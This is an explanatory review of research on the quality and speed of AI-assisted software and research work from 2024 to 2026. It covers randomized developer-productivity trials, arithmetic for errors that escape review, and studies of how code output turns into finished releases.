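# Measured quality of AI-assisted software and research work, 2024 to 2026

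## What counts as quality and how errors get through

Researchers measure the quality of software, legal documents and scientific papers written partly or entirely by AI. Most of their results date from 2024 or later. The largest share concerns software, partly because programmers adopted AI tools early and partly because so much of their work is public on GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code. *Agentic Much?* (2026) estimated that between 22% and 29% of GitHub projects used AI agents in February 2026, a range more likely too low than too high.

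People made mistakes in all of these fields long before AI, and each field has its own ways of catching them. AI tools increase the amount of work that needs checking. They may also change how often the work is wrong and how carefully people check it.

### Fast, passing, correct, useful

"Good" can mean several things here, and a piece of work can have one of these virtues without the others.

Speed is the time a person needs to finish a task. It matters whose time a study counts, because time that one developer saves is no gain if the next developer loses it working on the same code. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) timed developers who added a feature to a web application, some with AI help and some without. They then gave the code to other developers to extend by hand, because maintainable code should be easy for someone other than its author to change.

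Whether work passes a check depends on the check as well as the work. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, examined a widely used set of small programming problems. The published tests contain lines that compare a program's output with the right answer, but the testing code never ran those lines, so a program could pass without having its output checked. Farrag repaired the tests, screened the programs again, and still found 79 supposedly correct programs that failed on valid inputs.

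A program is correct if it meets its requirements on every valid input. Nobody can try every input, so in a study "correct" means that the best available check found no fault. Such a check can miss faults such as vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker can exploit, because they may never show up when the program handles ordinary data.

Work is useful if the person who receives it can use it without much repair. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, applied this standard in *Research Update* (2025), where its staff judged whether a project could accept an AI agent's code without substantial extra work. They marked the code down for missing or wrong core functions, but also for inadequate tests, missing documentation and bad formatting, so code that computed the right answer could still fall short.

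### From autocomplete to agents

A coding assistant is an AI tool that suggests code or answers questions while a person writes the program. A coding agent carries out a whole programming task, editing files and running tests by itself. GitHub Copilot, the first assistant to spread widely, launched in June 2022 as a kind of autocomplete that proposed code as the developer typed (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*). Agents followed in early 2025, editing many files and running the tests while the developer watched and approved. In May 2025 GitHub added an agent that works unattended on a remote machine. Developers assign it a task as they would a colleague, and it works until it has a set of changes to show them. Many tools now work as both assistants and agents.

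Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes a much larger setup at Cursor, which sells a coding tool. Thousands of agents ran for a week and made the vast majority of the changes to an experimental web browser. Lin expected the code to have imperfections, and Cursor did not intend the browser for outside use.

METR tracks the same progress with a "time horizon", the length of task, measured by the hours a human expert would need, that a model is predicted to complete half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, a model from August 2025. By May 2026, METR warned that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable because its set of tasks could not support them. The horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can manage, not how long the agent spends on it. It is a poor measure of usefulness because the tasks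 are self-contained and a program scores most of them.

The date of the tools therefore matters as much as the date of the study. Borg and colleagues ran their experiment in late 2024, so it provides evidence about assistants but very little about the agents of 2026.

### The path of a code change

A developer or an agent writes the change on a separate copy of the project and records it in commits, small bundles of edits that anyone can later undo. The developer then opens a pull request, a proposed set of code changes submitted for review before it joins the project. Automated tests run the code and check its output against expected results, and then somebody reads it. In open-source projects, a person called a maintainer decides whether to merge the change into the main version, ask for modifications or refuse it. The project later packages merged changes into a numbered release for users.

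Farrag gives a small example of an error a reviewer might catch. A function for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers was given 35 and 21. It called itself with 14 and 21, then kept repeating that call and never returned an answer. An AI reviewer traced the steps and swapped the order of the numbers in the repeated call, after which the function correctly returned 7.

Finding such faults is only part of what review does. Formal code review dates to a 1976 paper on inspections at IBM, and *The End of Code Review* (2026) recounts its mixed record since then. Reviewers' comments are mostly style corrections, minor improvements and questions about intent. Researchers at Microsoft concluded that reviews there did not catch deep logic errors and were valuable mainly for spreading knowledge of the code and keeping it maintainable. *The End of Code Review* uses this history to argue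 that agents should replace human inspection, so its account may overemphasize the failures. But the same history suggests that a project without human reviewers would lose some of the value of review even if agents found more bugs.

Agents' pull requests can still need repairs after a project merges them. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) studies those repairs and who makes them.

Human review is under strain. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Half of them said that pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI coding tools, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. These are opinions, and a company that sells AI code review paid for the survey. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon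 and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar strain at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. By August 2026, interactive AI agents there worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

### The path of a paper or a court brief

Text passes through similar stages with less automation. A researcher drafts a paper, checks the facts and references, and submits it to a journal or conference. An editor then asks a few specialists to review it and decides whether to publish. Readers may find errors after publication, and the journal can correct or retract the paper. A lawyer drafts a brief, checks it and files it with the court. The opposing lawyers, who have a strong motive to find fault, read it, as do the judge and the judge's clerks before the judge rules.

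Neither kind of document has a close equivalent to a suite of automated tests. A fabricated citation, a reference to a case, paper or other source that does not exist, is easy to expose at any stage, but only if somebody looks it up. Errors in the analysis behind a paper are harder to find. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews, some written by AI models, of papers from the Nature family of journals. One scientist remarked that a human reviewer would not have opened the raw code to find a fault that an AI reviewer had reported. This is only one scientist's remark, but it fits with how little time reviewers usually have.

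Some papers now come from automated research systems, AI software that plans a study, runs it and writes up the result with little human help. For these papers, AI may do much of the checking as well as the drafting.

### Counting what escapes

Some simple arithmetic applies to all these paths. The error rate is the share of work items that contain a given kind of error before checking. The detection rate is the share of existing errors that a check finds. An escaped error is one that remains after the work has passed its checks. Then:

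escaped errors = items × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

Suppose a team produces 100 code changes, 10% of them flawed, and its checks catch 60% of the flaws. Ten changes are flawed, the checks stop six, and four escape. The team then adopts an AI tool and produces 200 changes, still 10% of them flawed. Its reviewers have more to read and catch only 50% of the flaws, so twenty changes are flawed and ten escape. Output has doubled, but escaped errors have multiplied by 2.5, even though the error rate has not changed. To get back to four escapes at the new volume and detection rate, the team would have to cut its error rate from 10% to 4%.

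The formula gives every flaw equal weight, though some matter more to users than others. It also does not account for new flaws introduced while repairing detected ones.

The calculation is a little harder with several checks in a row. If automated tests catch 60% of flaws and a reviewer catches half of the rest, two out of ten flaws escape. But the reviewer's rate has to be the rate for flaws that the tests miss, which are probably harder to catch. The calculation is even less reliable if an agent reviews its own code, because an agent that misread the requirement when writing the code could repeat the mistake when reviewing it. In the survey that Kerner reported, 47% of respondents said their organizations rely on agents in this way.

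Then there is the good work that a check turns away. It does not alter the number of escaped errors, but it does alter the share of accepted work that is flawed, which is what a user of the software actually meets:

| Changes | Flawed | Flaws that escape | Good changes rejected | Changes accepted | Flawed share of accepted changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 94 | 4.3% |
| 100 | 10 | 4 | 30 | 64 | 6.3% |
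| 200 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 190 | 5.3% |
| 200 | 20 | 10 | 60 | 130 | 7.7% |

A check that rejected 60% of the first 100 changes at random would, on average, stop six of the ten flawed ones, matching the team's detection rate. It would also reject 54 of the 90 good changes. Of the 40 changes it accepted, four would be flawed, which is the same 10% as before the check. A detection rate therefore means little without knowing how much good work the same check rejects.

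In practice, a checker that catches more defects can also reject more good work. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) reports a test of several AI models as reviewers for an AI research system. The system's developers planted defects in copies of its code and mixed in 69 harmless changes. The models caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects that reached them and wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of the harmless changes. The developers chose the model that caught the most defects, which also rejected the most harmless changes.

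The more bad work there is to find, the smaller the share of a strict checker's rejections that are false alarms. Farrag estimated what would happen if AI reviewers had to explain each rejection and propose a fix. With 10 buggy programs in every 100, the reviewers would reject 9.9 of the buggy ones and 5.3 good ones, so about a third of their rejections would be false alarms. With 30 buggy programs in every 100, the same reviewers' false alarms would fall to about an eighth of rejections. These were short, self-contained programs, many with planted bugs, so near-perfect detection on them doesn't show how well the reviewers would detect bugs in a large project.

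### Where the evidence comes from

A randomized trial assigns the AI tool to people or tasks at random, so the groups differ only by the tool and by chance. A confidence interval shows the uncertainty due to chance by giving the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data, here at the 95% level. No other design is as good at showing that the tool caused the difference. However, trials are slow, and the tools may be out of date before the results appear. Trials also tend to use short tasks and volunteers. Some studies are only partly randomized. Borg and colleagues randomly assigned the code that each developer received in the second phase, so their comparison of maintainability is a trial, but they describe their figures on the first group's speed as observational.

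Researchers can study much larger samples by comparing people before and after they adopt a tool, then comparing that change with the change among people who did not adopt it. The comparison with non-adopters is essential because without it, a wider trend can be mistaken for an effect of the tool. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in projects that took up coding agents and found that their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. Reviews by 228 developers in projects without agent activity changed in much the same way, so Awan attributed the drift to wider changes in software development.

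The weak point is the comparison group. Developers choose when to adopt a tool, and they may do so just as a busy period begins. Those who seem not to have adopted it may be using AI privately, which would hide part of any effect, possibly including the one Awan measured. Demirer and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by matching each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. They also matched on the previous 12 weeks of activity, and ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI to check whether it produced an effect where none should exist. Their result could still reflect something else that changed during the year.

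Other evidence consists of counts of discovered errors, such as fabricated citations in court filings or vulnerabilities traced to AI-written code. A count proves that these errors happen and sets a minimum for how often. The individual cases can also show how an error got through. But a count rises when people search harder, and it leaves out errors nobody noticed.

A count of errors also doesn't show how often they occur. In an invented example, courts discover 50 briefs with fabricated citations in one year and 200 in the next. If lawyers filed 10,000 AI-assisted briefs in the first year and 80,000 in the second, the count quadrupled while the known rate fell by half, from 0.5% to 0.25%. Without the total number of AI-assisted briefs, nobody can tell whether lawyers and their tools were getting worse or better.

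Even a proper rate needs a human rate for comparison. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR had maintainers judge AI-written code changes without telling them who or what had written each one. It mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of those. A model with 34% of its changes accepted would therefore be at half the human level, and much of its apparent failure would come from the judges' strictness or inconsistency. METR points out that the comparison is still not quite even, because human developers usually revise their work after feedback, while the models had a single attempt.

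The denominator also matters in figures on human reviewers. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites an earlier study of Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser, in which 54% of code reviews missed bugs in changes that the reviewers approved. Because this is a share of reviews rather than bugs, it cannot be used in the formula as a detection rate. A detection rate requires knowing how many bugs the reviewers caught and how many nobody has found. Researchers can only estimate the second number, for instance by planting errors and counting how many of them reviewers catch.

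## Randomized trials of how AI tools affect developers' speed

The amount of code that reaches reviewers depends first on how fast developers produce it. Early randomized trials of autocomplete and similar AI features found speed gains of around a fifth to a quarter. In early 2025, a small trial of more capable tools found that they slowed experienced developers down, though the developers believed afterward that AI had made them faster.

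### GitHub Copilot at three companies

The largest trials with published results began at Microsoft in September 2022, at the consulting firm Accenture in July 2023, and at an anonymous electronics manufacturer that autumn. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the results for 4,867 developers. Microsoft and Accenture randomly chose who got access to GitHub Copilot, then an autocomplete tool. The manufacturer gave it to everyone within a few weeks, in random order. The main outcome was the number of pull requests each developer completed per week in their ordinary work.

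Developers who used Copilot completed 26.08% more pull requests, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is therefore roughly 6% to 46%.

That figure pools three noisy results: a 27% increase at Microsoft (standard error 13 points), 18% at Accenture (19 points) and 54% at the manufacturer (43 points). Only Microsoft's is clearly above zero. More precise estimates count for more in the pooling, so Microsoft's result gets about 64% of the weight and the manufacturer's about 6%, even though the manufacturer had the most developers.

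The results were imprecise, even with thousands of developers, partly because most developers completed no pull requests in a typical week and many ignored the tool. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks, and two reminder emails in February 2023 raised the share to 42.5%. Because developers chose whether to accept, the researchers compared everyone who got the offer with everyone who did not, then scaled up the difference to account for how few had accepted.

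In an appendix, Cui and colleagues report that over the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, developers offered the tool completed 3.9% more pull requests than the others. Scaling that difference, on the assumption that it came entirely from the minority who took up the offer, gives an effect of about 22% on that minority. The scaling also raises the standard error from 3.8 to 22 percentage points, and neither estimate is distinguishable from zero. The 26% estimate is more precise because it covers a longer period and gives more weight to the weeks when take-up differed most between the groups.

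The companies ran these experiments for their own purposes, and nobody registered an analysis plan in advance. Two of the six authors work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub. An earlier trial at Accenture was abandoned when the firm laid off 42% of the participants. It found a 39% drop in pull requests, but that estimate is very uncertain. Including it would lower the pooled gain to 21%. Code quality may also have suffered. At Accenture, developers with Copilot built their code (turned it into a runnable program) far more often, but the share of builds that succeeded fell by 17%. Cui and colleagues suggest that developers may have been building the program to test suggestions they had accepted.

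### Google's timed task

In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) timed 96 Google engineers on the same task in the summer of 2024. Using a single task avoided a problem with counting pull requests, which can rise because people split the same work into smaller pieces. Each engineer received ten files containing 474 lines of unfamiliar code and had to build a service that recorded messages from a fictional product. The task was complete when all the automated tests passed. Half of the engineers could use three internal AI features, which completed code as they typed, adapted pasted code to its new surroundings, and wrote code from plain-English instructions.

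Engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average and those without it took 114, a statistically significant difference. But the AI group happened to include more people who coded for at least five hours a day (44% against 28%), and heavy coders generally finished faster. After adjusting for this and other differences between the engineers, Paradis and colleagues estimated that AI cut the time by 21%, with a confidence interval from 40% less time to 3% more. If AI made no difference, a gap this large would still appear about 9% of the time.

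An earlier laboratory experiment with Copilot found a 56% reduction in task time. Paradis and colleagues think their effect was smaller mainly because the earlier study recruited freelancers with more varied experience. The earlier task, writing a very basic web server, was also easier. Google was evaluating its own product, which is a reason for some caution, but the tools work only inside the company, so outsiders could not have run the trial.

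### METR's early-2025 trial

METR recruited 16 contributors to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour, to time them on real work in code they already knew (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

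Each developer listed real bug reports, feature requests and other jobs, usually breaking up anything likely to take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A computerized coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed on that task. Because developers defined the tasks before the flip, AI could not affect what counted as a task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks, they could not use generative AI. They usually recorded their screens, reported their hours, and took the finished code through their project's normal review.

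The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed the cut had been 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were less accurate, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

A task that would take 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it but felt like 80. The developers misjudged the effect of the tool, but they predicted fairly well which tasks would be long and which short. Their forecasts correlated with actual times at about 0.6, whether or not they could use AI.

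### From task times to a percentage

The quantity METR wanted was:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

A value of −50% would mean that AI halved the time, and +100% that it doubled it. Dividing the raw averages gives 34% longer with AI. But the coin flips had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. Going by the developers' own forecasts, those tasks would have taken 116 minutes without AI, against 106 for the others. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression, a method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding another constant:

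log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

Here T is the time a task took, and F is the developer's forecast of that time without AI, used as a measure of difficulty. AI equals 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise. The terms α and δ fit the general relation between forecasts and actual times, and ε covers everything else that affected T. Developers made their forecasts before the coin flip, so its result could not have influenced the forecasts.

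Adding β to the logarithm of a time multiplies the time by e^β, so the model assumes that AI changes the time taken by a ten-minute task and a five-hour task by the same percentage, S = e^β − 1. METR's 19% corresponds to a β of about 0.17. The interval for β runs from about 0.02 to 0.33, and converting each end gives 2% and 39%.

Percentage changes in time and in output must be converted to the same measure before they can be compared. Someone who completes 26% more equal-sized tasks in the same hours spends 21% less time on each, so the results from Google and from the three companies are closer than they look. Someone who takes 19% longer on each task completes 16% fewer per hour.

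### Where the time went

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence for five and against six, and the evidence on the other nine was unclear. The groups they compared were small, so this part of the study is more useful for identifying possible causes than for proving them.

One likely cause of the slowdown is that the AI was unreliable. Developers kept fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. They often read, tested or edited code before rejecting it, which took time. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded the changes and wrote the code by hand. Developers also spent time on the code they accepted, with 75% saying they read every line and 56% saying they often had to make major changes.

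METR's staff watched recordings of 44 tasks with AI allowed and labeled what the developer was doing. Developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and about 4% waiting for it. They also spent time writing instructions for the AI, and were idle for a somewhat larger share of their time than when AI was not allowed. They spent a smaller share writing code and looking things up, but this did not save enough time to offset the added work and waiting.

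Another likely cause is that the developers knew their projects well. AI slowed them more on the kinds of task they considered themselves expert in and on tasks they could do without looking anything up. One developer who was new to Git hooks, small programs that run automatically at points such as a commit, estimated that AI saved three hours on the job. Another, who looked after a specialized part of a project, thought an agent could not possibly do better there. Much of what the developers knew was not written down, such as which odd-looking line had to stay so that older software would keep working.

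Developers kept using AI even though it slowed them down and they were free to stop. METR attributes this to their mistaken belief that it was saving them time. They may also have liked it for reasons other than speed, since some found the work less effortful with AI. After the study, 69% continued using Cursor.

### Objections to the slowdown

Inexperience with Cursor does not clearly explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used it before, but those with prior experience slowed down about as much as the rest, and leaving out each developer's first eight AI tasks made little difference. The one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience did work faster with AI. That could mean that long practice helps, but one person is very little evidence. METR also raises the possibility that heavy users get worse at working without AI, which would make the tool look better than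 it is.

The slowdown may have occurred because developers did more on each task when they could use AI. They wrote 47% more code relative to the task's forecast length, but this difference could be due to chance, and more code does not necessarily mean more functionality. If this explanation were right, developers who said AI had expanded their tasks should have slowed down more than the others, but they slowed down less.

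Becker and colleagues directly tested several other possible problems with the result. On tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was similar whether they measured time by the length of the recording (25%) or by the developer's own report (24%). Developers who used comparable editors for both kinds of task also slowed down by 24%, which suggests that being less comfortable in Cursor than in their usual editor didn't cause the slowdown. Developers rarely broke the rules, with three cases of forbidden AI use in 54 recordings.

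The small number of developers is a harder limitation to address. The calculation treats the 246 tasks as separate evidence, but they came from only 16 people, and another 16 might have responded differently. The tasks were also shorter than the developers' usual work. Becker and colleagues do not claim that AI slows down most developers. They thought that their results were compatible with large gains in new projects or unfamiliar code, and that better models might speed up even these developers.

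### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR started a second trial in August 2025, as agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading among open-source developers. Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones, some from smaller and newer projects, supplied more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* but warned that they were unreliable. The estimated change in time per task with AI was −18% for returning developers (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for new ones (−15% to +9%). Both estimates suggest a speed-up, but the intervals include the possibility of no effect.

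The first problem was that a growing share of developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI. These developers expect the most from AI, so those who did take part probably benefit less than average. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to accept the restriction.

Developers who did join chose which tasks to submit, and between 30% and 50% of them said they withheld some to avoid doing them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. AI saves 5 minutes on each of eight tasks and 80 minutes on each of the other two, for a total saving of 200 minutes out of 1,000, or 20%. If the developer withholds the two tasks where AI helps most, the measured saving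 is 40 minutes out of 800, or 5%. Randomization cannot fix this because it applies only to submitted tasks.

Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had been randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they abandoned the slowest of these tasks, the measured average time without AI would be too short, which would again make AI seem less helpful than it was.

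Finally, agents made it hard to measure how long developers spent on a task, because they often worked on something unrelated while an agent ran. If an agent takes two hours and the developer spends most of that time on another job, reporting the full two hours overstates the time spent on the task. Leaving out all the interruptions to check on the agent understates it.

METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the measured one, because the missing developers and tasks both lower the estimate. Its conversations with participants also suggested this. But it called the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change since early 2025. The selection seems to have affected a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, though that minority may include the people who benefit most from AI.

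In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) estimated how much the missing data could matter. AI cut task time by 6% across the whole sample, by 12% on tasks where the developer had expected AI to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. TFD then assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled the cases in the data where AI helped most. This raised the estimated overall reduction to about 20%. TFD acknowledges that this is only a rough illustration, and the estimate could be too low if the withheld tasks were like the one that AI would shorten from 20 hours to two.

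### What developers report about themselves

Surveys are much easier to run than randomized trials. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much AI increased the value of their work, the median answers were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times.

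AI can increase speed more than value because it changes what people choose to do. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive data display in an hour instead of three days, but if the display wasn't important enough to build by hand, it adds little value. METR therefore suspects that surveys asking only about speed overstate how much AI contributes.

METR has doubts about the value figures too. In its 2025 trial, developers' estimates of how AI affected their speed differed from the measured effect by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who know about that result, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. They may have been more realistic than others or may have overcorrected. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results of the work for two of them, and it judged both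 claims exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed answered the survey, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to answer than others.

Survey respondents thought that AI had already raised the value of their work by 1.3 times in March 2025, around the time METR's trial measured a slowdown. The two results do not contradict each other outright, because the people and the questions were different, but the trial shows that people at that time could be wrong even about the direction of the effect. METR knows of no other study that has compared felt and measured gains in the same people. Subtracting 40 points from a 2026 survey answer to correct for overestimation would be a mistake, since nobody has measured the gap with current tools.

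### Trials after the refusals

If developers won't work without AI, researchers can instead estimate time savings from records of their AI use. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a month of Claude Code records from seven of its technical staff. The records show roughly how long people spent directing the agent, but not how long the same work would have taken without it, which has to be estimated. The records also leave out work done with other AI tools.

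*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) reports a pilot trial that randomly assigned participants to use Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants had eight hours of working time to make a program for training an AI model run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design doesn't require anyone to give up AI, but it measures only progress between models, so it cannot show how either model compares with working unaided.

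A much larger trial in India, run in August 2026 by Logan Bennett and colleagues at Stanford University, did withhold AI from some participants, who were employees of a major IT services and consulting firm. The AEA RCT Registry's *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (2026) describes the plan. The researchers randomized 6,806 people and expected about 5,000 to attend. They assigned 849 to work without AI, 2,977 to use GitHub Copilot with the small model Claude Haiku, and 2,980 to use Copilot with a choice of Haiku and two stronger models, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus.

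Participants worked in two blocks of three and a half hours, each with seven programming tasks. The tasks required them to add features to one of the firm's internal applications. Its code had never been online, so the AI models could not have seen it in training. Participants received formal specifications in one block, while in the other they had to extract the same requirements from an interview with a non-programmer. The researchers expected AI to help less in the interview block.

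The main outcome was a score for correct work in a fixed time. Participants earned points only when their code passed automated tests, with two points for each test of a core function and one for each test of an unusual case. After each submission, they learned how many tests their code had passed, but they could not see the tests. The researchers also had the AI models attempt every task alone, to find out how much the people added.

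This design addresses some of METR's problems. Participants could not choose their tasks and did not learn whether they had AI until they logged in. The main analysis also includes everyone assigned to a group and scores unsubmitted tasks as zero, so people who gave up remain in the data. Scoring those tasks as zero could exaggerate the benefit of AI if people quit because they didn't have it. The researchers made the test harder for AI by removing tasks that the strongest model could solve at the first attempt. They gave AI to all the non-coders and assumed these participants would have scored zero without it, so the estimated gain for non-coders depends on that assumption.

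The researchers have finished collecting data but had not published results by early December 2026. Until they do, no large published trial compares working with the coding agents of 2026 to working without AI.

### Why the results differ

The finished trials are easier to compare as changes in time per task. The figure for the three companies is converted from the number of pull requests, which assumes that developers worked the same hours and that each pull request contained the same amount of work.

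| Trial | Tools | Developers and code | Outcome | Change in time per task (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Copilot autocomplete, 2022–2023 | 4,867 employees, ordinary work | Pull requests per week | −21% (−32% to −6%) |
| Paradis and colleagues | Google's internal features, 2024 | 96 engineers, unfamiliar code | Time on one set task | −21% (−40% to +3%) |
| Becker and colleagues | Mostly Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, early 2025 | 16 experts, their own projects | Time on tasks listed in advance | +19% (+2% to +39%) |
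| METR follow-up, returning developers | Late-2025 tools, including agents | 10 experts, their own projects | Time on tasks listed in advance | −18% (−38% to +9%) |
| METR follow-up, new developers | Late-2025 tools, including agents | 47 experienced developers, their own projects | Time on tasks listed in advance | −4% (−15% to +9%) |

The confidence intervals for the three companies and for METR's first trial do not overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between them. METR's follow-up is too imprecise to distinguish between no gain and a gain as large as Google's.

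More capable tools have not always produced better results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far more capable than the Copilot of 2022, yet the trial that used it found a slowdown. One possible reason is that reading and undoing an agent's bad changes takes much longer than ignoring a bad autocomplete suggestion. METR's returning developers went from slower to apparently faster with AI, which could reflect better tools, more practice, or both. The lower pay and withheld tasks in the later trial also make it hard to compare with the first.

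The evidence is mixed on whether AI helps experienced developers more than less experienced ones. At Microsoft, newer employees increased their output by 27% to 39%, depending on the measure, and longer-serving ones by 8% to 13%. At Google, senior engineers seemed to gain more than junior ones. Neither difference was statistically significant. The Stanford researchers predicted that AI would help more experienced people more. They measured career experience, coding knowledge and skill with AI separately, so their trial may be able to separate the effects of the three.

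Familiarity with the code looks like a better explanation for METR's first result. Google's engineers had to find their way around code they had never seen, which AI can speed up, while METR's developers already knew their way around theirs. Within METR's trial, AI also did worst on the most familiar kinds of task. However, many of the developers at the three companies also worked on code they knew, and they appeared to gain, so familiarity cannot fully explain the result.

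Results also depend on what researchers measure. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed research on coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes, of which a typical study used five. METR timed tasks that developers had defined in advance, so splitting up the work could not improve the result. Splitting up work can raise a count of pull requests, but those counts come from months of ordinary work at real companies, which a timed task can only approximate.

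*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of a rollout at Microsoft, makes a related distinction between what developers report, how they perform on controlled tasks and what they ship. A gain in one need not carry over to the next. Borg and colleagues tested how easily other developers could change the code later, but none of these speed trials did. Using data from 718 firms, Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026) found that only part of the gain in coding reached the firms' software output.

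## How much of the extra code becomes finished software

Writing code faster helps only as far as later stages, such as review and release, can keep up. In a hypothetical example, a team writes 12 changes a week and its reviewers can handle 15. If an AI tool doubles the team's output to 24, the team will finish 15, a gain of 25%, and the other nine will wait for review.

Most speed trials measure a single stage of the work. Two large studies from 2026 followed the work through several stages, and both found that the amount of code increased much more than the amount of finished software did.

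### Smaller gains at later stages

Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers, some of whom adopted autocomplete in 2022 and others of whom adopted coding agents in 2025. They separated agents that a developer supervises from agents that work unattended. The table shows how weekly output had changed 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. For autocomplete and supervised agents, the change is relative to a matched developer who had not adopted the tool. For unattended agents, the figure is the agent's own output as a percentage of what the developer previously produced.

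| Weekly output per developer | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Unattended agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects contributed to | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | +30% |

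Demirer and colleagues add up the effects of the three kinds of tool and round the totals to 180% for commits, 50% for projects and 30% for releases. The totals are meant to describe a developer who uses all three, but the effects come from different groups of people.

"Projects" means the number of projects a developer contributed to in a week, which can rise without anyone starting a new one. "Releases" means the number of the developer's recent projects that published a new version that week. A project that publishes on a fixed schedule could put twice as much into each release without raising this count, so the 30% may understate the gain.

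The averages also count every developer equally, however little they produce. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55%, but their total output rises by only 11%. This matters because the least active developers had the largest percentage gains. With supervised agents, commits rose by 217% in the least active quarter and 62% in the most active quarter.

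Lines of code are the least informative measure, since agents tend to write longer code than people do for the same job. Commits rose much more than releases, and longer code doesn't explain that gap. Developers splitting their work into smaller commits doesn't explain it either, because the average number of lines per commit did not fall.

The release figure is less certain than the others. It covers only developers whose projects had published a release in the 11 weeks before adoption, which excludes most of the sample. It also varies by tool. Releases rose by 29% among people who adopted Claude Code, but hardly at all among those who adopted GitHub Copilot's supervised agent or OpenAI's Codex. Claude Code may be better at helping people finish software, or it may have attracted developers who would have benefited more from any agent.

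### Whether adopters were simply busier

Matching reduces the bias that arises when developers adopt a tool during a busy period. Each adopter's counterpart from the year before had also opened a pull request during the corresponding day or week, so both were active at the time.

For comparison, Demirer and colleagues analyzed two tools without AI, GitHub Pro (a paid subscription) and Docker (which packages software so it runs the same way on different computers). In the first week, commits rose by 137% among new GitHub Pro subscribers and by 413% among new Docker users. People are clearly busier than usual when they adopt a tool, but these increases faded within about five weeks. In the long run, GitHub Pro had no effect and Docker users made 23% more commits, compared with 109% more for users of supervised agents. Docker itself may make developers more productive, so 23% probably overstates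 the remaining bias.

The autocomplete results are also consistent with the randomized trials at three companies, since the 11% rise in pull requests falls within those trials' confidence interval.

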